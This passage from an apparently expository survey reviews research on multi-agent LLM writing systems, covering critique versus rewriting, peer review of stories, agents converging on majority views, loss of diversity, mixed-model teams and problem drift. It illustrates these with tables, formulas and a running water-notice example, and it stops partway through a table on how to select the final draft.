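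A second model helped somewhat in detecting unfaithful sentences. Wan and colleagues measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful sentences. Discussion between GPT-4o and Claude reached 74.3% on summaries of media interviews and 80.2% on summaries of meetings, compared with 72.7% and 77.7% for Claude alone. Two copies of the same model did no better than Claude alone on either set.

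### Choosing a critique or rewriting it

After two agents each write a critique, they can either read each other's and rewrite their own, or vote for one of the existing critiques without changing its wording. The table shows how often the resulting critique identified the same error as the human annotator when the system used its own detection step.

| Agents | Each agent alone | Choosing a critique | Rewriting critiques |
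| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 67.1% | 69.5% | 62.1% |
| Two copies of Claude | 68.3% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 67.1% and 68.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |

Choosing a critique helped a little or made no difference, while rewriting made the critiques worse in every case. One reason is that an agent that chooses only has to return a number, so the software can tell when the agents agree and stop the discussion. Choosing also preserves a precise critique word for word, whereas each rewrite can lose the quoted error or explain it away. When two copies of GPT-4o rewrote their critiques, the share that found no error rose from 29.3% to 35.0%. More rounds of rewriting lowered the quality further, while more rounds of choosing raised it. But as with selecting a draft, the result can't be better than the best candidate, which may be why the gains were so small.

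Wan and colleagues evaluated the final summaries with MiniCheck, a model trained to check whether a document supports a sentence. Higher scores mean more faithful summaries.

| Method | Interviews | Meetings | Chat dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original summary | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o rewrites the summary directly | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o criticises, then refines | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
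| GPT-4o alone does all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Best combination of agents | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Asking GPT-4o to fix summaries without first writing a critique made them worse on two of the three sets. Having it write a critique first improved them on all three, and this accounts for most of the total gain on meetings and chat dialogues. Using multiple agents instead of one added 3.2 points on interviews but only about one point on the other two sets, and none of these differences was statistically significant. On a faithfulness rating from 1 to 5, multiple agents tied with the single agent on interviews, scored slightly lower on meetings, and scored higher on chat dialogues.

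These scores measure only faithfulness, so a reviser could raise them by deleting every doubtful sentence, even if the summary became less useful. The group also lost its advantage without a source document to check against. On long answers to general questions, refinement by GPT-4o alone raised a fact-checking score from 62.8 to 71.9, while the best combination of agents raised it to 70.2.

### When a good critique fails

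A critique can correctly judge whether a solution is right and still be of little use. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from an older benchmark that counted a critique as good if it correctly said whether a solution was right or wrong. The assessors rated 30.1% of the critiques as low quality, and most of these (26.0% of all the critiques) had the correct verdict. Tang and colleagues propose judging a critique by the correction it produces instead. This works well for mathematics, where a program can check the new answer, but is harder to do for a notice or an essay.

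Judging critiques by their results also assumes that the writer can act on good advice. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this assumption with feedback guaranteed to be complete and correct. A program checked each draft against explicit requirements, such as an exact word count and a list of phrases to keep, and reported every violation. The model then had up to eight attempts to fix the text. Across 19 models, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the first draft did not explain the differences. Given the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 76.2% of cases, while the larger Qwen3 14B met them in 17.1%. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

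Counting words is a mechanical task that the best models now do almost perfectly. A designer who runs many agents on a small model to save money can't assume that model will count as well, and may blame the critic for the reviser's mistakes.

The annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) list four ways a revision can fail. The writer may ignore the feedback, make only some of the requested changes, announce a change without making it, or fix the fault but break something else. The last is particularly dangerous in a short text, where an editor may follow the critique exactly by correcting the drinking advice, but drop the telephone number to make room.

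### Peer review among story writers

A story has no source document or word count to check it against. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether peer criticism helps with this kind of writing. Three agents with fixed personas, such as a humanistic writer and an ecological writer, each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words. Each agent then reviews the other two's first drafts for qualities such as originality, character and imagery, and revises its own story using the comments it receives. The agents never see one another's revised stories. The researchers call this blind peer review, although each agent has read the others' first drafts.

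They compared the method with four others on 100 prompts, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B as the writer:

- **Single agent:** one model writes one story.
- **Teacher:** one agent advises and criticises several student writers, who then revise.
- **Debate:** agents without personas challenge one another's drafts and refine their own.
- **Discussion:** agents with personas read one another's drafts and update their own over several rounds, without a separate reviewing step.

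GPT-4o scored each story from 0 to 5 on scientific concepts, logic, characters, world-building and ethical themes. The researchers also measured novelty by comparing the stories with about a thousand classic science-fiction books. Lexical novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of word frequencies, $p$ for the story and $q$ for the books:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

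It is zero when the story uses words in the same proportions as the books and grows as the proportions diverge. They measured semantic novelty as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the story's text and that of the most similar passage in the books. The judge scores below are averages over the five criteria.

| Method | Judge score | Lexical novelty | Semantic novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
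| Single agent | 3.54 | 2.233 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 2.356 | 0.393 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 2.501 | 0.424 |
| Discussion | 3.84 | 2.597 | 0.435 |
| Blind peer review | 4.00 | 2.638 | 0.441 |

Peer review came first on all five criteria. Its largest lead over discussion was in world-building (4.04 to 3.74), and the two were nearly level on scientific concepts (3.98 to 3.94). The single agent's scores varied much more than peer review's, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 compared with 0.2 to 0.3, so some of the average gain probably came from fewer very bad stories.

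It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from criticism. Unlike discussion, peer review adds written critiques and hides the revised drafts, and the experiment did not test either change alone. The teacher method also had explicit critiques, yet it scored below discussion, which had none. The researchers suggest that one teacher's comments may have pushed all the students in the same direction, but the result does show that adding a critic is not enough by itself.

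The novelty results are weaker evidence than they seem. Li, Song and colleagues hid the revised stories to stop the agents' work from becoming more alike, but they measured novelty by comparing each story with old books, not with the other agents' stories. They acknowledge that random or incoherent text would also score well on these measures. The novelty gaps between discussion and peer review were also small, and discussion scored slightly higher on a further measure based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

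Nine students rated the peer-reviewed stories on the same five criteria. Their average scores, from 3.94 to 4.02, were almost identical to GPT-4o's, and their scores for individual stories correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61 to 0.69. But the students read only the stories from peer review, so their ratings can't confirm that people would prefer these to stories from the other methods. Peer review also cost about nine times as much as generating a single story. Using more than three agents lowered the scores on every criterion, possibly because each writer had too many comments to act on.

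### One critic for each aspect

Another way to organise criticism is to make each agent responsible for one aspect of the text. *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbot replies, with separate agents for factual accuracy, fit to the user's profile and coherence with the conversation. A planner decides which agents a reply needs and in what order, and gives its reasons. Each chosen agent then rewrites the reply and passes it on. The only written guidance comes from the planner, so the agents act more as specialist editors than as critics.

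On conversations that needed both facts and personal details, an LLM judge scored the unrefined replies 56.8 out of 100. Refinement by one agent responsible for all three aspects raised the score to 67.5, and the full system raised it to 74.4. When the single agent repeated its work, its score fell to 61.2.

These numbers are weaker evidence for dividing the work than they appear, because the full system used a newer and better model for fact-checking. When every agent ran on the older model, the system scored 68.8. If the single agent also ran on the older model, then dividing the work by aspect added little more than a point, and the better fact-checker added most of the remaining gain. Eight people also rated replies, giving the full system 82.9, unrefined replies 65.5 and Self-Refine 44.4, but they did not rate the single agent that covered all three aspects.

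The order of the agents also mattered. In tests with three fixed orders, replies were most engaging when the profile agent went last and most factually grounded when the fact agent did, probably because later agents partly undo earlier repairs. In the water notice, an agent in charge of friendly tone could easily soften "do not drink" after the safety agent added it.

### Whether stated disagreement changes anything

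Many debate systems try to get better criticism by telling agents to disagree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested such instructions on 50 political and social survey questions that have no correct answer. Two or three agents first answered separately, each choosing one of the survey's options and explaining its position in a paragraph. They then replied to one another over four or five turns. For each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to test every position and concede nothing without a reason, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, the agent also reported its current option and position, and how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

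The tone of the instructions had a very large effect on how much agreement the agents reported. They strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones, depending on the models and the size of the group. They also mostly agreed when given no instruction about tone, with strong agreement in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies. Under hostile instructions, most replies in pairs running on the same model moved from strong to qualified agreement, and only 12.0% expressed disagreement. In pairs from different model families, 43.7% of replies expressed qualified disagreement. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' agreement labels mostly confirmed those labels, so the text itself had become more critical, not just the labels.

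At the end of a debate, agents still held their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The share of recipients who answered with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share who changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. In the two-agent debates, when an agent strongly agreed with its partner's objection, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, though each type of group had at most 20 such cases.

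Qian did not measure text quality or whether debate improved the answers. Keeping an opinion is not a fault when no answer is correct, and an agent can improve its reasons without changing its answer. In one exchange, two agents rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. When one objected to the other's argument that university is a fundamental right, the other conceded the point in its written position but kept its answer. That would be a real revision in an essay, but a count of changed answers would not include it.

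The study is better evidence about hostile prompts. Telling an agent to object produces objections, but it does not give the other agent a fact or consideration it lacked. In one of the debates where an agent did switch, its partner had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on differences in behavior, but has not yet tested this.

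## What happens to the drafts when agents read one another

Qian's agents objected to one another at length but rarely changed their answers. When agents read complete drafts and then rewrite their own, the texts do change, and they usually become more alike. This is called convergence, and it can mean very different things. Suppose that the resident and the editor both wrongly say the water is safe at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, while the engineer correctly says to wait for the laboratory. After one round of reading, the three notices could become more alike in any of these ways:

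- **Correcting an error:** the resident and the editor notice the laboratory test in the engineer's draft and change their advice.
- **Yielding to a majority:** the engineer sees that two drafts say 6 p.m. and drops the laboratory test.
- **Copying phrasing:** all three notices now open with the same apology but still disagree about the water.

A similarity score rises in all three cases, so it can't tell a reader whether the notice got safer or more dangerous.

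Agents can also share more wording without agreeing more. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three small models commented on 20 economic events and forecast their effect on inflation. Agents that could read one another used more of the same words than agents working alone, under all three debate procedures tested. But their forecasts clearly moved closer together under only one procedure, in which a judge ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the next round. Some of that agreement may come from silencing an agent that disagreed.

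Over very long exchanges, texts can instead converge in meaning. Evans (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran groups of models for 200 to 1,000 rounds and found that this happened even while the wording continued to vary. Thirteen attempted remedies, including changes to prompts, sampling settings and the mix of agents, did not reliably restore the variety. Writing systems rarely run for more than five rounds, so the study points to a long-run risk but does not measure what happens to drafts over so few rounds.

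### Why repeated views gain weight

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical account of how a majority view can take over. They assume that a model reads its prompt, infers an underlying idea $\theta$ (such as "safe once a laboratory clears a sample"), and then writes a response that expresses this idea. Let $x$ be the task, $z_j^{(t)}$ the response of agent $j$ in round $t$, $Z^{(t)}$ all $n$ responses from that round, and $\phi_i$ everything that characterises agent $i$'s model, such as its training data and architecture. The probability of agent $i$'s next response is then proportional to

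$$\sum_{\theta} \underbrace{P\big(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid \theta, \phi_i\big)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i)}_{\text{what the agent would write alone}} \; \underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{n} P\big(z_j^{(t)} \mid \theta, \phi_i\big)}_{\text{influence of the responses it reads}}$$

This formula has one factor for the task and one for each response. Suppose a draft that says "safe at 6 p.m." is twice as likely to come from the wrong idea, "safe when supply returns", as from the right one, "safe after a test". Each such draft doubles the odds of the wrong idea, so ten of them multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which could outweigh even a fairly clear statement in the task.

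Estornell and Liu derive three results from this:

1. If all the agents have identical models, then as their number grows, the probability that a round leaves the most likely idea unchanged approaches 1. Debate becomes static.
2. If $m$ of the responses express the same idea, then as $m$ grows, that idea alone determines what an agent writes next.
3. If $m$ agents share a misconception, the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as $m$ rises.

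The first two results are limits for very large groups, but most systems use three to five agents. In the example, two wrong drafts and one right one, each with the same factor of two, together only double the odds of the wrong idea. The mathematics also depends on the strong assumption that once an agent has settled on an idea, its wording no longer depends on the task or on the drafts it has read. This rules out copying phrases. It also means that the drafts count as separate evidence even if one agent copied from another, whereas a careful human editor would discount the copy. Finally, every agent in the model receives the same input, so the first result doesn't strictly apply to agents with different roles.

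Estornell and Liu tested the basic prediction by preparing 11 responses to a question, planting a particular answer in some of them, and measuring how often a model then gave that answer. As predicted, the more responses contained the planted answer, the more often the model repeated it. Showing the model only the five most different responses reduced the effect.

They then combined this filter with two other changes. One kept the responses most relevant to the question, and the other had a model refute misconceptions in them before the next round. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 61% correctly on its own, 63% after ordinary debate among six copies, and 69% after debate with all three changes. Some of the changes made results worse when used without the others. The models are old, but the result suggests it helps to control what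 agents read as well as how many agents there are.

### Abandoning a correct answer

When questions have known answers, researchers can tell whether an agent that changes its answer is correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct answer, which a similarity score can't show. Wynn and colleagues tracked every change of answer in groups of three small models over two rounds. The agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and agents that had kept their correct answers in the first round were more likely to abandon them in the second.

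These counts need some care, because a group that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose. The accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate avoids this problem:

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
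| One Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral-7B | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in every group that Wynn and colleagues tested, including those not shown here. It often helped in mathematics, perhaps because agents can check one another's working. A claim that water is safe to drink is closer to the common-sense case, since "safe at 6 p.m." includes no working to check.

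Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. Such an instruction gives agents no new way to tell which answers are correct. It did not significantly reduce the number of changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

Newer models have the same difficulty when one agent holds a crucial fact. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which four agents had to reach a decision. All four had evidence pointing to the wrong option, but only one or a few had the facts pointing to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs after discussion. The engineer with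 the laboratory result faces the same problem. Putting that result in every agent's prompt avoids it, but only when the designer knows in advance which facts matter.

Discussion does little to correct errors that the agents share from the start. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, compared panels of up to eight models from different families with human reviewers on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors, and all eight models together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' judgments shifted together during rebuttal and discussion, and the shared errors persisted. Mueller tested six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none made the models' judgments independent again while also improving the panel's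 scores.

### Good ideas that only one model has

Open-ended text has no correct answer for an agent to abandon, but a good idea can disappear in much the same way. Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, measured how many ideas survive when several models contribute to one text. The test used eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Three models answered each prompt separately, and Krishnan produced a final text in one of three ways:

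- **Blending:** a fourth model wrote a new text from the three answers.
- **Peer review:** the models used llm-council, a program by Andrej Karpathy. As Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes Karpathy's description, the models review and rank one another's work before a "Chairman" model writes the final response.
- **Selection:** a model picked one of the answers and returned it unchanged.

A model then broke every answer into small units, such as an observation, a mechanism or an image, and grouped those that meant the same thing. Two judges rated each idea without knowing which model had proposed it or whether it had survived.

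Of the highly rated ideas that only one model had proposed, blending kept 22%, peer review 24% and selection 37%. One of the lost ideas was a plan to repair a damaged customer database by asking users to confirm doubtful details, such as their address, the next time they logged in. The blended texts read more smoothly and were more complete, so someone reading only the final version might never notice the missing ideas.

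Some loss is unavoidable. Once the water notice includes the six shared points, it has room for only four of the twelve unique ones. But picking one of three answers at random would be expected to keep about a third of the ideas unique to one answer, and both ways of writing a new text kept fewer.

Krishnan also found that peer review kept about a third of the ideas that several models had proposed, compared with a quarter of the unique ones. This result is less reliable. Picking a whole answer at random should preserve at least two thirds of the ideas that appear in two or more of the three answers, yet Krishnan's selection method kept only 24%. Either there were too few shared ideas to give stable percentages (Krishnan notes that the number was small), or the matching step missed ideas that the final text reworded.

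### Better texts, slightly more alike

The most thorough test of convergence in writing comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who asked what happens when someone runs the same debate repeatedly on the same prompt. They ran six methods 15 times each on 1,150 prompts, with two rounds of revision in every debate:

- **Single draft:** one agent writes one text.
- **Self-Refine:** one agent repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own text.
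- **Voting:** five agents write independently and a judge picks one text.
- **Debate:** five agents with identical instructions read one another's drafts and revise, and a judge picks one text.
- **Debate with personas:** the same, with an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian.
- **Creative-MAD:** the researchers' own version, which tries to keep the drafts apart.

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is for the model Qwen3-8B and the second for Gemma-3-12B. Quality is the average rubric score from an LLM judge:

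| Method | Scientific ideas | Essays | Practical problems | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single draft | 66.5 / 75.3 | 73.7 / 82.1 | 64.2 / 76.9 | 74.9 / 78.0 |
| Self-Refine | 69.7 / 81.8 | 74.7 / 83.9 | 68.2 / 78.9 | 76.6 / 80.2 |
| Voting | 67.2 / 76.3 | 74.2 / 82.4 | 66.9 / 77.4 | 76.5 / 80.9 |
| Debate | 74.0 / 82.5 | 80.6 / 84.9 | 76.3 / 81.1 | 80.2 / 84.3 |
| Debate with personas | 72.2 / 81.9 | 82.3 / 85.0 | 76.6 / 81.0 | 81.4 / 84.1 |
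| Creative-MAD | 71.5 / 82.2 | 82.8 / 85.1 | 76.4 / 80.2 | 80.4 / 84.2 |

Diversity is the Vendi score (the effective number of different texts) of five final texts from separate runs, so the highest possible value is 5:

| Method | Scientific ideas | Essays | Practical problems | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single draft | 2.54 / 2.69 | 1.52 / 1.71 | 1.52 / 1.67 | 2.24 / 2.64 |
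| Self-Refine | 2.59 / 2.72 | 1.58 / 1.77 | 1.53 / 1.67 | 2.25 / 2.57 |
| Voting | 2.58 / 2.66 | 1.54 / 1.72 | 1.52 / 1.66 | 2.21 / 2.61 |
| Debate | 2.47 / 2.44 | 1.47 / 1.68 | 1.48 / 1.60 | 2.21 / 2.58 |
| Debate with personas | 2.58 / 2.70 | 1.67 / 1.75 | 1.53 / 1.68 | 2.27 / 2.65 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 / 3.51 | 2.24 / 1.92 | 1.67 / 1.82 | 2.68 / 2.98 |

Ordinary debate scored 2.8 to 12.1 points higher on quality than a single draft in every case. In head-to-head comparisons against all the other methods, it won 44% to 68% of the time, compared with 6% to 24% for voting. The ranking of methods stayed nearly the same when the researchers limited text length, so longer texts don't explain the gain.

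Debate reduced diversity slightly, lowering the score by between 1% and 9% compared with single drafts. Most of the similarity between drafts was there before any agent had read another's work. Five essays that Qwen wrote independently counted as only 1.52 different essays.

Debate also used more drafts than voting did, with 15 per final text (five agents writing three versions each) against five. Nguyen and colleagues did not test voting with 15 drafts, but their other experiments suggest that the number of drafts isn't the main explanation. With Qwen, three agents revising for two rounds wrote nine drafts and scored 73.8 on scientific ideas and 75.1 on practical problems. Five agents revising for one round wrote ten drafts and scored only 69.9 and 67.5, about the same as Self-Refine. More rounds raised the scores further, to 78.0 and 79.4 after five, while diversity fell from 2.54 to 2.38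 on scientific ideas and from 1.50 to 1.40 on practical problems.

Some of this convergence is by design. In each round, an agent's prompt contains its own last draft and the others' drafts, with instructions to filter out clichés, combine the best elements, and build a new answer directly on the result. Five agents that follow these instructions with the same material will produce similar texts.

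### Keeping the drafts apart

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the convergence to two processes, and Creative-MAD includes a remedy for each. Agents with identical instructions have nothing to keep them to a particular approach, and agents that read every draft see the most common view repeatedly.

The method assigns each agent a way of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) and repeats it in every round's prompt to keep the agent's approach stable. It also shows each agent only the two drafts that differ most from its own, to weaken the majority's influence. If $e_i$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s draft, the software picks the two agents $j$ with the largest $1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$.

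Agents with job personas wrote first drafts about as varied as those of agents with assigned ways of thinking, but their drafts then converged about as fast as those of agents with identical instructions. Assigning ways of thinking slowed convergence, and limiting which drafts each agent read slowed it more. The choice of drafts mattered as well as the number. When each agent read two drafts, the diversity score for scientific ideas was 2.75 if the software chose the most similar drafts, 2.88 if it chose at random and 3.04 if it chose the most different. Quality hardly changed, but it dropped noticeably when each agent read only one draft.

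Creative-MAD's average quality was within 1.2% of the best method's on Qwen and 0.4% on Gemma. Compared with ordinary debate, quality dropped most on scientific ideas with Qwen, from 74.0 to 71.5. People compared sets of five texts for 40 prompts and found the Creative-MAD set more diverse for 35 of the prompts. The method uses about 30% fewer input tokens than ordinary debate because each agent reads less.

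But the averages don't show that some answers were unusual but failed to do what the prompt asked, which would be serious in a public notice. One prompt asked how to carry an antique lamp home using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. Creative-MAD reflected on the relationship between object and container and never explained how to carry the lamp. When asked for a haiku, it wrote an essay about haiku. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method suits prompts with many acceptable interpretations and is riskier where the format is fixed.

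### Could each debate settle on something different?

Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that diversity among the agents in each session is necessary for diversity across sessions. They argue that if the agents in every session end up with nearly identical drafts, the final texts of separate sessions must also be alike.

Drafts can converge within each debate without the final texts becoming more alike across debates. Suppose the water company runs three separate debates, and all the agents settle on the engineer's notice in the first, the resident's in the second and the editor's in the third. Each debate has converged completely, but the company has three different notices. The proof rules this out only by assuming that final texts move closer across debates when drafts move closer within them, which is the point in question. Conversely, every debate could end with five very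 different drafts, and the final texts could still be alike because a judge with fixed tastes picks the emotional one each time.

Whether debate makes the results of separate sessions more alike depends on what the agents in each session settle on. Suppose a draft is just a number, and first drafts vary at random with variance $\sigma^2$. If five agents settle on the average of their drafts, the results of separate sessions are more alike, with variance $\sigma^2/5$. If they settle on one of the five drafts at random, the variance remains $\sigma^2$. In both cases, the agents within each session agree completely.

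The results don't look like pure averaging. Debate reduced the diversity score of Qwen's five essays from 1.52 to 1.47, whereas averaging would have reduced it to roughly 1.1 if the essays were all equally similar to one another. The estimate is crude because each rewrite also adds random variation.

The claim is more plausible as a tendency. Separate sessions use the same model and prompt, so they probably favour the same few ideas. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the final drafts of five sessions, those from ordinary debate overlapped heavily, while those from Creative-MAD formed separate groups. Voting used the same kind of judge as debate but didn't reduce diversity much, which suggests that most of the loss of diversity in debate came from agents reading one another's drafts rather than from the judging.

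Using different models may do more for diversity than either remedy. When the five agents ran on five different models, ordinary debate on practical problems scored 2.63. This was lower than the 2.89 for voting but well above the 1.67 and 1.82 that Creative-MAD scored with a single model.

None of this matters much to a company that needs one notice, because it has no use for five versions from five debates. It does need the laboratory test to still be in the drafts when the decision-maker reads them. Diversity within a session therefore matters more here than diversity across sessions, even if the second doesn't depend on the first.

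### When mixed teams lose their advantage

If agents on different models start further apart, they also have more to lose by converging. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested this on 11 optimisation tasks, such as finding short routes, packing circles and designing molecules, where a program can score any solution. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with the same computing budget. For each method, they took the score after the agents had interacted and subtracted the score of the same agents working independently, on a scale from 0 to 1:

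| Method | Same model | Mixed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain: each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| One agent plans and others do the parts | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Revising and debating slightly helped teams whose agents all used the same model, but hurt teams that mixed models. Ann and colleagues call the loss in mixed teams the interaction tax. Mixture-of-Agents, in which the proposers never see one another's work, avoided it. No multi-agent method beat the best single-agent method on average across the tasks.

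The mixed teams were compared with a stronger baseline, the best of three independent solutions from different models. The averages are based on very few tasks. One of them, a problem in analysis named after Paul Erdős, accounts for nearly all of the effect of the solve, review and refine method. Without it, the averages become +0.003 for a single model and +0.001 for mixed models. On that task, GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer every time, which happened to score best. The penalty for debate remains without the Erdős problem, but much of it comes from one other task.

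Ann and colleagues also report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 once agents had read one another's complete solutions, but the figures in their appendix show that the fall came from merging. In the appendix, 0.315 is the distance for Mixture-of-Agents before merging and 0.229 is the distance after, while the distance for debate is 0.312. On most tasks the merging model copied the best proposal, which would produce this fall.

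Individual runs provide better evidence of agents abandoning their own approach, which wasn't always harmful. In one debate, an agent tried an inventive fractal-like construction. After reading it, another agent switched to a standard method, and the score improved from 597 to 157 (lower is better).

The study also tested when critique helps, using two tasks in which a solution is worthless if it breaks a rule. In Knapsack, the agents choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. A critic can add up the weights and suggest an item to remove. In 3AP-Free, the agents choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 without including three that are evenly spaced, such as 10, 20 and 30. A critic has to search many combinations to find a violation.

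| Valid solutions out of 10 | Same model | Mixed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack, debate | 2 | 10 |
| Knapsack, solve, review and refine | 1 | 2 |
| 3AP-Free, debate | 6 | 0 |
| 3AP-Free, solve, review and refine | 6 | 3 |

Ann and colleagues conclude that critique helps only when the fault is easy to find and repair. On tasks with less strict rules, the first round of critique made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs. Their explanation is sensible and fits the difference between "the notice says 6 p.m. but the laboratory reports at noon" and "make it more engaging", but it doesn't fit another of their experiments well. When Gemini worked alone as solver, reviewer and refiner, 47% of solutions were valid on Knapsack and 73% on 3AP-Free, compared with 0% on both when taking the best of several independent attempts. Critique therefore helped more on 3AP-Free, where faults were supposedly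 harder to find. The problem in 3AP-Free may be how different models respond to one another's criticism, but ten runs per condition are too few to tell.

Ann and colleagues warn that the tax may not transfer unchanged to open-ended writing, and results from Nguyen and colleagues give good reason to take this seriously. When they used five different models, debate scored 85.6 for quality on scientific ideas, compared with 79.2 for picking the best independent draft. On practical problems, the scores were 84.1 and 78.8. An optimisation task rewards a single excellent solution, which an ill-judged change can ruin, whereas a text can often absorb another agent's good point without losing its own.

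### Problem drift

Discussion can also make a text worse without anyone yielding to a majority. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what they call problem drift, in which agents gradually move away from the task and their results deteriorate. They measure it by comparing the agents' solution $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ after each round $r$ with a reference solution $y$, using a score $M$ between 0 and 1:

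$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M\big(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y\big) - M\big(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y\big)$$

Three agents with expert personas, all running Llama-3.1-70B, discussed each task for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn. A debate counts as drifting if its score shows a net fall over several turns, and as recovering if the score later returns to its original level.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, among those that drifted | Ended better than after turn 1 | Ended worse than after turn 1 |
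| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| Summarising | 74.6% | 19.0% | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Translating | 76.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Following exact instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Strategic reasoning questions | 6.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

The contrast between writing and answering questions looks large partly because of the scoring. A multiple-choice answer drifts only if the agents switch to a wrong option. For text, the researchers scored similarity to a reference version, so any change of wording can lower the score slightly and count as drift. If the agents had only reworded their texts at random, about as many debates should have ended better as worse. Summarising came fairly close to that balance, but in translation five debates ended worse for every one that ended better.

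The setup also forced the agents to discuss the task for at least five more turns after they first agreed, which they did within two turns in 99% of cases. Eight human experts examined 170 drifting debates and could mark several problems in each. The most common were a lack of progress (60 debates), poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity, including overanalysis and insignificant changes (43). Only 35 debates involved going off topic or failing to follow the instructions. Problem drift therefore usually meant that agents had run out of useful things to say and kept making small changes, rather than that they had strayed from the task.

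Becker and colleagues tried two remedies: regenerating the bad turn and adding an agent that gives feedback on the discussion. When they used reference answers to identify exactly when a debate was drifting, regenerating the turn reduced the number of drifting debates on knowledge questions from 49 to about 36 out of 373, and the feedback agent reduced it to about 40. A real system has no reference answers, so it must detect drift another way. Their detector found 57% of the cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Even so, with this detector, regenerating turns reduced the average accuracy lost over seven turns of debate from 4.65 percentage points to 2.59, and the feedback agent reduced a smaller model's loss from 3.66 points to 0.08.

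They did not report how well these remedies work on writing. Stopping once the agents agree would use less computation, but it would lose the improvements that some debates make later, including more than a third of those on summaries. Agreement is also not always a good sign, because three agents can quickly agree on an error, such as the claim that the water is safe at 6 p.m.

Becker and colleagues found that quality falls over seven turns, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it rises over five rounds, but the two studies measured quality differently. Becker and colleagues scored each text on its closeness to a reference text, and Nguyen and colleagues used an LLM judge to assess qualities such as originality and persuasiveness. A translation or a water notice can become more pleasant to read while moving away from its source, so extra rounds are safer when someone checks each new version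 against the facts in the original request.

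## How the decision-maker selects or merges

However many rounds the agents run, the water company still has three notices at the end and can post only one. Designers have four ways to finish:

| Decision | What comes out | What it gains | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | The answer that most agents gave | No single judge's taste decides the result | It works only when answers can match exactly |
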